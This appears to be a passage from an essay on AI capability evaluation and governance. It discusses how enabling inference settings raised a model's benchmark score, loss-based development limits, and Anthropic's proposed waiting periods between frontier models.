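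Changing a model's settings can raise its score as much as further training can. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised older text, compared with the official 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two scores may not cover the same games. The model's weights were the same in both cases. If users will be able to change such settings after release, evaluators should test with them enabled or assume that the model can do considerably better than its score.

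Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, defined by loss and other measurements, and stay above them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Such a limit would at least restrict a quantity that changes during training. But developers would need separate limits for later training and for settings, because both can add abilities without lowering the loss. The 0.68–0.70 window is an expectation, and the theory of phase transitions does not show that it is a physical boundary or that 0.71 is safe.

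Another proposal is to add waiting periods to development. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model until January and asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. A wait gives evaluators more time to test the existing model and prepare safeguards, which is useful if testing is the bottleneck. But the next model can still differ from the last one by just as much. To reduce the risk of passing a threshold without noticing, the developer also has to take smaller steps between models.
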